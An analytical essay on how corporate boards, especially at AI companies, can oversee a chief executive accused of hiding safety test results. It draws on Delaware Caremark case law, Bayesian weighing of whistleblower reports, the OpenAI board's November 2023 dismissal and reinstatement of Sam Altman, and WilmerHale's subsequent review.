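The opposing duty takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case. Directors breach it if they make no real effort to set up a system for getting information, or if they have one and consciously ignore what they learn from it. Blue Bell's board allegedly had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring management to report on it. The directors answered that the company had safety manuals, outside audits and government inspections, and that management regularly briefed them on operations. Strine found this insufficient because managers discuss operations at almost every board meeting. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold little except ice cream, so the directors had to try to monitor it themselves. A court would probably treat model safety the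 same way at a company that sells little except AI models.

Courts usually require only that directors try to oversee the company. Shareholders tend to lose these cases when the board had a relevant committee, a rule requiring regular reports or an outside monitor. Strine cites an earlier case in which the court dismissed a claim about an audit committee even though management had deliberately kept the information from it. Directors deceived by their chief executive are therefore fairly safe from liability if they had a reasonable oversight system.

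In a case about the drug maker Teligent, the court held that a board can't leave management to decide whether and when to report on compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. But it dismissed the claim that the directors had ignored warnings, because they apparently hadn't understood how serious the warnings were. The claim against the chief executive for ignoring the warnings survived under officers' own duty of oversight, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Court Lets Bankruptcy Admin Press Suit Against Ex Pharma DOs* (2025). Directors who know less are harder to accuse of ignoring warnings, which gives them an incentive to stay uninformed. The duty to set up a reporting system only partly corrects this.

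### When an anonymous report becomes a red flag

Delaware courts call a warning that directors can't safely ignore a "red flag". *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*, by Weinstein, Richter and Ranga, reports that courts often haven't treated an accusation from staff as a red flag, because an accusation doesn't prove wrongdoing. The paper examines a 2025 ruling on Regions, an American bank, in which the court did treat one as a red flag.

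In November 2019, Regions' former deputy general counsel sent the board a draft complaint saying that the bank was charging illegal overdraft fees and had fired him for objecting. The board had reasons to doubt him, because he had lost his job and his main complaint was that the bank had discriminated against him by promoting a woman. But his work had included identifying legal risks, and he explained in detail which practices broke which rules. The court treated his complaint as a red flag. Ducayet and Armbruster, in *When a Whistleblower Complaint Becomes a Board-Level "Red Flag"*, add that letters from legislators and action against other banks were not red flags by themselves.

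The directors hired a law firm to investigate, but the bank kept charging the fees until July 2021. It later agreed to pay $191 million. The federal consumer finance regulator found that the bank had delayed while it looked for other revenue to replace the fees, and the court held that such a deliberate delay could show bad faith. Hiring lawyers was not enough to rule that out, especially as the bank had blacked out much of the minutes dealing with the law firm's advice. The ruling let the lawsuit continue but did not find the directors liable. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear an early appeal in *John M. Turner, Jr. v. Katherine Richards Brewer*, an order by Seitz (2025).

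Because the evaluator can't give a name and job title, directors have to rely more on the details of the accusation. If the evaluator gives the name of the test, the date it failed and the date of the draft that included it, directors can check those facts in an afternoon, which they can't do with a claim like "safety is being ignored," and they will find it harder to defend doing nothing. Some of those details also make the evaluator easier to identify.

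An August 2026 ruling by the Delaware Court of Chancery shows how hard it remains to hold directors liable. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing aircraft in flight because workers had removed four bolts and not replaced them. Shareholders argued that the board had seen dozens of red flags about manufacturing, and set out 95 pages of routine reports as evidence. The court dismissed the case. A red flag must create "a need to act so clear" that ignoring it amounts to consciously disregarding a duty, and it must point to misconduct similar to what caused the harm. The court also set aside several employees' accounts of retaliation because the shareholders hadn't shown that the directors knew of them.

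Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, read the Boeing dismissal as confirming that board oversight claims are difficult even after an event that makes headlines. But an earlier suit over Boeing's safety oversight ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). The D&O Diary's *Del Court Board Failed to Respond to Sexual Misconduct Red Flags* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the court also let a claim proceed against directors of eXp World Holdings, a property company, who had allegedly covered up sexual assaults and retaliated against a whistleblower.

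Under the Boeing ruling, directors may weigh business risks as they see fit but may not permit breaches of the law. Launching a model with a worrying test result could count as a business risk. But if the launch also breaches the company's safety framework, and therefore SB 53, an evaluator who quotes the relevant commitment makes it much harder for directors to treat it as only a business risk.

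The law on liability is a poor guide to whether directors should look into a report. Courts use it to decide whether directors acted in bad faith, usually after something has gone wrong. But the directors in the evaluator's case have ten days and need to know how likely the accusation is to be true.

### How far one report should move a director

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Imagine 1,000 boards, 50 of which have a chief executive who ordered staff to hide a failed test, so the starting probability is 5%. Suppose someone reports this at 20% of the companies where it happened and at 2% of those where it didn't, which makes a report ten times likelier if the charge is true. The boards then receive 10 true reports and 19 false ones. A director holding one of the 29 should put the probability at about 34%. (That this equals NAVEX's substantiation rate for anonymous reports is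 a coincidence.)

Directors can do the same calculation with odds. A 5% probability is odds of 1 to 19, and directors multiply those odds by how many times more likely each new piece of evidence is if the charge is true than if it is false. If a report is ten times more likely when the charge is true, it raises the odds to 10 to 19. A second report of equal strength, from someone with independent first-hand knowledge, raises them to 100 to 19, or a probability of about 84%.

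| What the directors learn after the first report | How much likelier if the charge is true | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive denies it | 0.96 times | 34% |
| A colleague repeats what the evaluator told them | 1.05 times | 36% |
| A second person reports independently, from first-hand knowledge | 10 times | 84% |
| The board's own search finds a written order to hide the test | 30 times | 94% |
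| The board's own search finds no such order | 0.41 times | 18% |
| A search by the chief executive's staff finds no such order | 0.92 times | 33% |

A chief executive's denial should barely change directors' minds, because they should expect one whether or not the accusation is true. If 99% of innocent chief executives and 95% of guilty ones would deny the charge, a denial lowers the probability of guilt by at most about one percentage point. A director who has worked with the chief executive for years may give it much more weight than that. A denial is more useful when it includes details that someone can check. For example, if the chief executive says a second run of the test found no problems on Tuesday, the directors can ask for the results.

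The colleague's account adds little because the colleague would probably repeat the evaluator's story whether or not it was true. Five people who all heard it from the evaluator are still one source. Even two eyewitnesses who saw the test disappear from the draft will both wrongly suspect a cover-up if neither knew about a clean second run. The person the chief executive told to delete the test would be a better second witness because that person may know why.

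The example assumes that directors who control the search would find a written order in 60% of cases where the accusation is true, and would mistake something else for one in 2% of cases where it is false. If the chief executive's staff do the searching, the 60% falls to 10%, because they may miss the order or remove it. If they found nothing, that would be almost no evidence of innocence. An innocent chief executive should prefer a search that the board controls, because finding nothing would then be stronger evidence in their favor.

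The starting probability matters too, and friendship can distort it. A director who starts at 1% instead of 5% reaches only 9% after one report and about 50% after two. Strine dealt with a similar difficulty in the Blue Bell case, where one director owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a fundraising campaign to name a college building after him. The lower court thought the director was independent because he had once voted differently from the chief executive on a governance question. The Supreme Court disagreed because deciding whether to sue someone tests a relationship far more than an ordinary vote. Deciding whether a friend lied to the board is more like deciding whether to sue. Directors could each write down a starting probability before discussing the report, which would at least show where they differ.

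With a 34% chance that someone hid a failed safety test from them, the directors shouldn't dismiss anyone, but they would be foolish to launch the model without checking. A few days' delay is minor compared with that risk.

### Evidence worth seeking

The best evidence is what directors would be much more likely to see if the accusation were true than if it were false. They should ask each witness what they saw themselves and who told them the rest, and interview witnesses separately to keep their accounts independent. They also need original records, such as a test's raw output or a briefing's edit history, because a summary written after the accusation may reflect the dispute. In 2023, OpenAI's independent directors received evidence about chief executive Sam Altman from Ilya Sutskever, who worked with him.

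Directors also need to choose whom they meet. If the chief executive picks three engineers to reassure the board, the directors should expect reassurance whether or not the accusation is true, so they learn as little from it as from the denial. They could learn a good deal by picking three engineers themselves from the list of people who ran the test. After the Boeing accident, the board's safety committee arranged for some of its members to join an inspection of the factory that built the aircraft. A board that already makes such visits will find it easier to make one after an accusation.

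### Private sessions, advisers and logs

The easiest improvement is a regular private session between independent directors and the people who run safety tests. Directors can ask which results the staff expected to see in the briefing but didn't. A safety lead who fears the chief executive may still give a false answer, but lying to a director is harder than staying silent about a briefing someone else edited.

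Most directors would need help judging the answer. The board can hire and pay its own adviser to explain whether a scoring fault invalidates a test. Finding an independent one is difficult because many of the people who understand these tests well work for AI companies or hope to. The adviser should at least have no other business with the company and report only to the independent directors.

Direct access to logs would help most in the evaluator's case. The directors' adviser could compare the safety tests that staff ran on the model with those listed in the briefing and ask about any difference, so the directors wouldn't need to read millions of lines themselves. This would reveal the deleted test even if no one reported it. For the comparison to work, the testing system should copy each result automatically to storage that the chief executive can't alter.

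Even this would miss a test that staff ran outside the system, or never ran because the chief executive told them not to. Similarly, the workers at Boeing who removed the bolts made no record of doing so.

Boeing also shows that a well-organised board can still miss important problems. According to Compliance Podcast Network's *Boeing, Caremark, and the Evidence of Good-Faith Oversight*, the board's safety committee included directors with engineering and aviation experience and met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It also received updates on Speak Up, the company's channel for staff concerns. Management told the board that workers were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps and that its efforts hadn't yet brought meaningful improvement, but it also described the training and analysis under way. That record protected the directors in court, but it doesn't establish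 how many accidents the committee prevented. There is also little direct evidence on whether private sessions or log access would work better.

The main objection to all three remedies is that they undermine management. Staff who lose an argument with the chief executive could take it to a director, and a director who comments on a test may seem to be giving an order. Engineers might write less frankly if they expect the board to read their logs. A chief executive who feels watched may tell the directors less, as Adams and Ferreira predict.

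Directors can avoid much of this by only asking questions and letting the chief executive give the instructions, unless the full board or an authorised committee decides otherwise. The objection is strongest against frequent private conversations about strategy, where the board needs the chief executive to be candid. Comparing two lists of tests gives little reason for it, because a chief executive who has hidden nothing loses no authority when the lists match.

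The usual deference to management also makes less sense once someone has accused the chief executive. According to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule*, Delaware courts let directors form a committee that excludes a fellow director if they have a rational reason, such as a fear that the person will share confidential information. The Delaware Code lets the board delegate nearly all its powers over the business to such a committee. The independent directors could therefore authorise a committee to demand the test records and postpone the launch while it reads them.

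## OpenAI in November 2023: executives' evidence against the chief executive

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, after two senior executives accused him of dishonesty. They reinstated him the following Tuesday. This case shows in more detail than any other how an AI company's board judged its chief executive, because most of the people involved later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, so his lawyers wanted testimony that made Altman look dishonest. OpenAI's lawyers questioned some of the same witnesses and exposed most of the gaps in the evidence.

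### How the evidence reached the directors

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was its chief scientist and one of its six directors. The others were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had first told the three independent directors about his concerns in conversation. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots.

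Sutskever answered with a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman. He sent the memo on Altman as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Altman testified that the dismissal took him completely by surprise, according to Quartz (2026).

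Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it wasn't feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with him. Several directors then left for unrelated reasons, reducing the board from nine at the start of 2023 to six by November. The four who voted against Altman were therefore a majority, which they would not have been in January. An equally accurate memo could have achieved nothing a year earlier.

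None of this evidence went through an anonymous hotline. Sutskever sat on the board, had a vote and knew which directors to approach. Most or all of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that the two had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". An evaluator whose test was deleted has none of these advantages, although the directors did hear about one important incident from an ordinary employee.

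### What Altman had not told the board

That incident took place in India, where Microsoft tested GPT-4 in a version of its search engine Bing in 2022, before OpenAI had released the model. The Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review risky models before release, had not approved it. A director learned from an employee, not from Altman, that the release had gone ahead without a completed review. According to a letter to Altman from Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, Microsoft at first denied the test and changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

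Microsoft ran the test, so the accusation against Altman is that he failed to tell the directors about it. They could have checked this easily by comparing when he learned of the test with what he told them at later meetings. An evaluator's report would be equally useful if it identified one omission and its date.

The directors had also heard nothing in advance about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, testified that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about the lack of notice. Zilis considered Altman a friend, but she has four children with Musk, so she isn't a neutral witness. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as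 a research preview, and an executive could honestly have failed to foresee how important it would become. The India case is the stronger example, because the missing safety approval would have mattered to the directors even if few people had used the model.

A third dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later model that OpenAI released in November 2023. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, Toner testified that the model came out without the safety panel's review and that Altman had told the directors it didn't need one. McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly attributed this view to OpenAI's legal department. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* appears to link McCauley's testimony to a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India, probably merging this dispute with the one over Microsoft's test a year earlier.

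Toner said Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information" about safety risks. McCauley said this mattered because OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to resist pressure from investors, and could only do so if the company's leaders kept it informed. By the end, she said, the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as Piedmont Exedra reports.

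The directors therefore had their own reasons to distrust Altman before they read the memo. Toner testified that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had significantly strengthened the board's own.

### What Sutskever hadn't checked

The memo was long, but several of its claims were poorly supported. Sutskever acknowledged under questioning from an OpenAI lawyer that he had heard them only from Murati and had not spoken to the people who could have confirmed them.

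| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Person he could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misstated a company lawyer's view on safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati | Jason Kwon, the lawyer |
| The start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying what Brad Lightcap had told her | Lightcap, an OpenAI executive |
| Altman had subtly retaliated against Murati for her criticism | Murati | Diane Yoon, who attended meetings between the two |

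Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him to speak to the people named. He had fully believed Murati. The Y Combinator claim was third-hand by the time the directors read it, and Paul Graham, a co-founder of the firm, later publicly denied that Y Combinator had fired Altman.

Much of the 52-page memo was therefore one witness's account. The screenshots deserve more weight than Murati's recollections, because an authentic message from Altman shows what he wrote regardless of who supplied it. However, whoever chooses the screenshots can leave out other messages that would change the meaning of those included.

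The claim about Kwon was the easiest to settle. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided GPT-4 Turbo didn't need to go to the safety panel. When a lawyer asked whether she understood Altman to be telling the truth, she answered no, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She had already checked with Kwon and found that his account didn't match Altman's. Sutskever could have learned this first-hand by calling Kwon, but when questioned two years later, he still didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. Accounts of the trial also disagree on whether it had. Toner testified that it hadn't, but according to one summary of Murati's testimony, Murati made sure that it did.

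Kwon worked for Altman and might have told him about a call from the directors. They could have reduced that risk by collecting the other evidence first and calling Kwon last, perhaps on the morning of the dismissal. If he had confirmed Murati's account, they would have had evidence of a specific false statement about safety, supported by a witness from the legal department. If he had contradicted it, they would have avoided relying on one of the memo's most serious accusations.

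Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several other people, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He didn't know whether anyone had followed this up, and had not discussed it with the other directors. He later called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". The memo should have been such an invitation, but the directors apparently treated it more like the end of an investigation.

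### Altman's account and the verdict

Altman denied the accusations. At the trial, Musk's lawyer named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he wasn't aware of what they had said but didn't agree, according to Local News Matters (2026). He called himself honest and trustworthy. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he spoke of "misunderstandings" with the directors and said "I was not trying to deceive the board". He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal".

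OpenAI's later directors also defended Altman. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers had joined the board as part of the deal for his return. When Toner made similar accusations in 2024, they published a reply saying they had found him forthcoming in six months of working with him (described in Fortune, 2024). They were well placed to judge how he treated them, but they had not been on the board when he allegedly withheld information from Toner and McCauley. A chief executive who has just survived a dismissal also has unusually good reason to keep new directors informed.

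Misunderstandings could explain some of the evidence. Murati told the court that she worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). A manager who avoids conflict can do this by agreeing with whoever is in the room, without planning to deceive anyone. If Altman told a colleague that lawyers had cleared a model when they hadn't, that is harder to explain. Even if nobody intended to deceive them, directors can't supervise the company properly when they repeatedly learn about releases from Twitter or from staff.

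The witnesses had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats and had reason to defend their decision to remove Altman. Sutskever had founded a competing company, but he still owned OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His testimony that Altman had lied is more credible because it went against his financial interest in OpenAI.

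Musk sued over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury found after two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, as The Decoder (2026) reports, so the court never decided whether Musk's claims had merit. Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI's victory didn't clear Altman of deceiving the directors, and a victory for Musk wouldn't have proved that he had deceived them.

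### From dismissal to return

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. The next day, they told Altman on a video call and removed Brockman from the board. The only reason they gave in their public statement was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned from the company the same day.

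The directors had not warned Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. When he asked them what Altman had done, they gave him no specific incidents. Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial* quotes his testimony that the phrase about candour "just didn't sort of suffice". He called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city". Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so it was reasonable for Nadella to want an example.

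Over the weekend, McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing an "evil coup". If so, employees were hearing a vivid account from Altman and Brockman but had only a single sentence from the board. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the company's mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. In principle, a charity formed to make AI safe could do more good by closing than by continuing dangerously, and Sutskever could imagine extreme cases where this was true. But he didn't think November 2023 was one of them, and Toner's answer is unlikely to have reassured employees.

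The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, especially Toner. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic had raised. The directors evidently had no settled plan for who would run the company.

Murati was meant to provide continuity as interim chief executive, but she soon worked for Altman's return. Field reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that the two exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In them, Murati told Altman that the directors had given her all their reasons for removing him. She also confirmed that D'Angelo knew she had rehired Altman. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming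 site Twitch.

Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employees who wanted to join. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed. On Monday morning, Murati texted a Microsoft executive that the directors were close to resigning.

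Altman returned on Tuesday. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. The jury also saw texts in which Altman and Nadella discussed new directors, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI. Both statements could be true, but an accused chief executive and his largest investor should not have been discussing who would replace the directors who had judged him. The new board hired an outside law firm, WilmerHale, to review the dismissal.

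### Evidence, process or power

Weak evidence explains at most part of the failure. The memo's sourcing was weak, and directors who had checked its claims could have defended their decision with more confidence. But almost none of the people who forced the reversal had read the memo, so its flaws can't have persuaded them. Nadella complained that he had received no evidence. Murati had supplied much of it and later stood by her criticisms of Altman at the trial, but she still wanted him back in 2023.

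Some employees who signed the letter weren't judging Altman's honesty either. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Sutskever gave a similar reason, that he was trying to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Better proof that Altman had lied would not have removed those fears, so someone could believe the whole memo and still sign the letter.

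Poor process explains more. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way about the dismissal, and he was badly wrong. The directors made Murati interim chief executive without making sure she would defend their decision in public. Toner later complained that Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising "that she was the wind". Toner described Murati's influence well, but the directors should have found out before Friday whether Murati supported the dismissal. Murati testified that her complaints were "completely management related". She may have wanted the directors to make Altman a better manager, while Sutskever wanted them to dismiss him.

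The directors' most damaging mistake was keeping quiet about their reasons. They had a reasonable case for this, because specific examples might have exposed Murati as a source and invited a lawsuit from Altman. Altman texted Murati that weekend that he feared the directors were preparing lawsuits against him, so both sides had reason to worry about being sued. But the directors could have described the test in India without quoting Murati. It concerned safety, an employee had already raised it with a director, and one sentence would have been enough to explain it to staff. Without an example, employees who trusted Altman had no reason to change their minds, and those with doubts couldn't use the directors' explanation to persuade others.

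Murati testified that the directors had not followed a trustworthy process and had not been transparent about the dismissal. The criticism about transparency is fair with regard to the other employees, but Murati is poorly placed to make it. She knew the reasons and, according to Toner, showed no interest in telling her team how much her own conversations with the directors had contributed.

The remaining explanation is that no process would have saved the decision, because the directors lacked the practical power to enforce it. Their legal position was stronger than that of most boards, since OpenAI's parent was a nonprofit and no founder or investor could vote them out. But the company's value lay mostly in its staff, and Microsoft could employ them, supply the computers they needed and continue using OpenAI's technology under its existing agreements. Once Microsoft had offered to hire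 them, the employees could threaten to leave without risking their careers, and if they had left, the directors would have been overseeing a company with few staff.

This explanation is strong, but it probably overstates how inevitable the outcome was. Each employee's decision depended partly on what they expected the others to do. If Murati and Sutskever had both told the staff on Friday what they had told the directors, and the directors had given Nadella one or two verified incidents before the announcement, fewer people might have concluded that the company was about to collapse. Microsoft might have made the same offer anyway, and many employees had shares as well as loyalty to consider. The directors' poor process made a difficult position almost hopeless within a weekend.

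To prepare better, the directors would have had to tell more people, and Altman had allies almost everywhere they might have looked for support. The most promising compromise was to keep the inquiry secret until they had checked a few decisive claims, then brief Murati, Nadella and a successor within the same few hours, shortly before telling Altman. He would have had little time to organise against them. The directors would also have learned, before anyone signed the dismissal, that Murati was unwilling to defend it.

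## Outside investigations of a sitting chief executive

Directors who can't settle an accusation against the chief executive themselves usually hire a law firm to investigate it. Outside lawyers don't depend on the chief executive for their jobs, and they have more practice than most directors at questioning reluctant witnesses. But they answer the questions their client asks, using the records and witnesses they can get. Whoever chooses the questions and controls that access can limit the findings before the interviews begin.

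OpenAI's new directors commissioned an outside investigation after Sam Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023. McDonald's and BP each had outside lawyers investigate their chief executive, accepted the results, and later had to investigate him again.

### Setting up the investigation

A law firm takes instructions from its client, and if the general counsel signs the engagement letter, the firm will report to someone who works for the accused. It is better for a special committee, a temporary group of directors without conflicts of interest, to hire the firm, receive its findings and approve its bills. The committee should also ask what other work the firm does for the company. A firm that earns millions a year from the company's contracts and lawsuits has a reason not to upset the chief executive.

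Choosing the committee is difficult. In the evaluator's case, the directors who approved the launch are witnesses. Directors who joined later would avoid that problem, but the accused chief executive may have had a say in choosing them.

The committee then has to write down what it wants to know. Lawyers might need two weeks to answer "Did the chief executive order staff to delete this test?" Answering "Has the chief executive withheld safety information from the directors?" would take longer, but it would also uncover three earlier deletions that the evaluator never heard about. With an unlimited scope, though, the investigation can turn into an expensive search through someone's whole career for anything embarrassing. A reasonable compromise is to start with the accusation and let the lawyers pursue similar conduct wherever they find signs of it.

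The lawyers need records that the accused hasn't chosen for them. They should copy email and chat messages from the company's servers as well as from the chief executive's phone, because messages deleted from the phone may still be on the server. To search a personal phone, the company usually needs the owner's consent or an earlier agreement that allows it, and messages set to disappear may be gone anyway. The committee can still ask for the phone and take a refusal into account.

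Witnesses will want to know who will learn what they said. The lawyers represent the company, not the witness, and American lawyers normally explain this at the start of an interview. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that legal privilege, which lets clients keep communications with their lawyers out of court, can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers. But the privilege belongs to the company, which can give it up without asking the employee, so an honest investigator can't promise complete secrecy. The committee can promise to keep interview notes away from management and leave names out of the findings. Without such a promise, a safety engineer who expects the chief executive to keep the job has good reason to say very little.

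The lawyers can deliver their findings as a full report, a short memo or a spoken briefing, and the directors decide how much to publish. Privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a message in which the chief executive ordered the deletion doesn't become privileged because a lawyer has read it. Publishing the lawyers' report may waive the privilege over it, and possibly over the interview notes behind it. Many companies instead publish a summary, and the client chooses what it includes.

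### WilmerHale's review for OpenAI

The directors who left OpenAI in November 2023 demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving, according to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, The Verge's interview with a reporter who later examined the review for the New Yorker. The new board chose Bret Taylor and Larry Summers to oversee the investigation. They interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, as OpenAI (2023) announced on 8 December.

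Neither Taylor nor Summers had taken part in the dismissal, which was an advantage. Adam D'Angelo, the third member of the new board, had voted for it and was an obvious witness. But Altman had helped choose both Taylor and Summers, the committee's two members. GeekWire describes texts from 21 November, shown at the Musk trial, in which Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo to Microsoft's executives. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers too "mercurial" to risk. Altman replied that he would accept Summers given their conversations, but complained about the arrangement in the same message, so he doesn't seem to have got the board he most wanted. Taylor and Summers later wrote in The Economist that the old board, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had asked them to serve. Although letting both sides approve new directors is a sensible way to end a fight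 over a company, it is a poor way to choose people who will judge one of those sides.

Altman stayed off the board until the review ended, but he ran the company throughout, so employees who gave evidence against him did so while he was their boss. *An OA update*, a commentary written shortly before the result, quotes the journalist Eric Newcomer, who found it odd that OpenAI's communications staff were making very favourable statements about Altman while the board was still investigating him. The commentary also gave an 85% chance that OpenAI would never release the full report, but didn't consider that there might be no report.

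OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024, three months after hiring WilmerHale. The firm had conducted dozens of interviews, with members of the old board, executives, the old board's advisers and others, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It examined problems that people had brought to the old board and others that the firm found itself. The committee said it had given the firm the resources and authority for a comprehensive review, and that the firm had briefed it several times.

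The investigation was substantial, but the number of documents is less informative than it looks, because someone who sends and receives 200 emails and chat messages a day accumulates 30,000 in five months. OpenAI didn't disclose whose documents the lawyers read, who selected them, whether they included messages from personal phones, or what confidentiality the witnesses had.

According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that:

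- A breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to the dismissal.
- The old board's public statement accurately recounted its decision and its reasons.
- The decision did not stem from worries about how safe or secure the products were, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
- The old directors believed that dismissing Altman would ease internal management problems, and didn't expect it to destabilise the company.
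- They acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.
- They acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The committee recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Greg Brockman. The board did so, declared its full confidence in both men and returned Altman to the board. It also elected three more directors, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors.

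### What the findings leave open

Later evidence has supported the criticism of the old board's process. Ilya Sutskever testified in 2025 that he hadn't checked several of his most serious claims with the people who could have confirmed or refuted them.

The finding about Altman is much harder to interpret. A board may dismiss a chief executive for nearly any reason and is hardly ever obliged to, so "within its discretion" and "did not mandate removal" would both be true of almost any dismissal. An outsider can't learn from either phrase whether Altman misled the directors, as they had alleged. Even the finding that their public statement was accurate is ambiguous. WilmerHale may have agreed that Altman had not been "consistently candid", or it may have concluded only that the directors sincerely believed this and had no hidden motive.

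In their 2024 Economist article, Taylor and Summers used the finding on safety to reject the idea that a safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. They added that Toner and McCauley had given ample input to the review. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, replied that this attacked a straw man, because the old board had complained about Altman's candour and had never claimed an immediate safety problem. Marcus is right about the board's statement, but candour and safety are hard to separate in this case. McCauley later testified about Altman's "resistance to oversight" and about lies, as Local News Matters reports. Some of the disputed statements concerned whether models had been through a safety review.

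David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, applied a stricter standard at the trial. He testified that if a chief executive released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, a board could not accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour and had supplied the facts he was asked to assume. Even so, given his testimony, OpenAI could usefully have published whether WilmerHale found that Altman had made a false statement about a review. If the firm found that he had, the board should have explained why it kept full confidence in him. If it found that he hadn't, saying so would have helped Altman much more than the phrase "did not mandate removal" did.

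### The report that nobody wrote

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that WilmerHale's investigation at OpenAI had not produced a written report (summarised by Tech Brew). Farrow told The Verge that the firm gave its findings only in oral briefings and that the public got only a press release of about 800 words. He contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which led to published reports hundreds of pages long. The comparison is a little unfair, because those were listed companies whose accounting had deceived the public. OpenAI was private and had less reason to publish, though it could still have had a written report for its directors.

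The lack of a written report has already led to a dispute. Altman told the New Yorker he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", in a passage quoted in thezvi's commentary on the article, *OpenAI #16*. Farrow acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed. If WilmerHale had written a report, the directors could check who had received a copy. Instead, they have to rely on people's memories, and Taylor is the only member of the special committee still on the board. Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of his emails with Jeffrey Epstein (Fortune, 2025).

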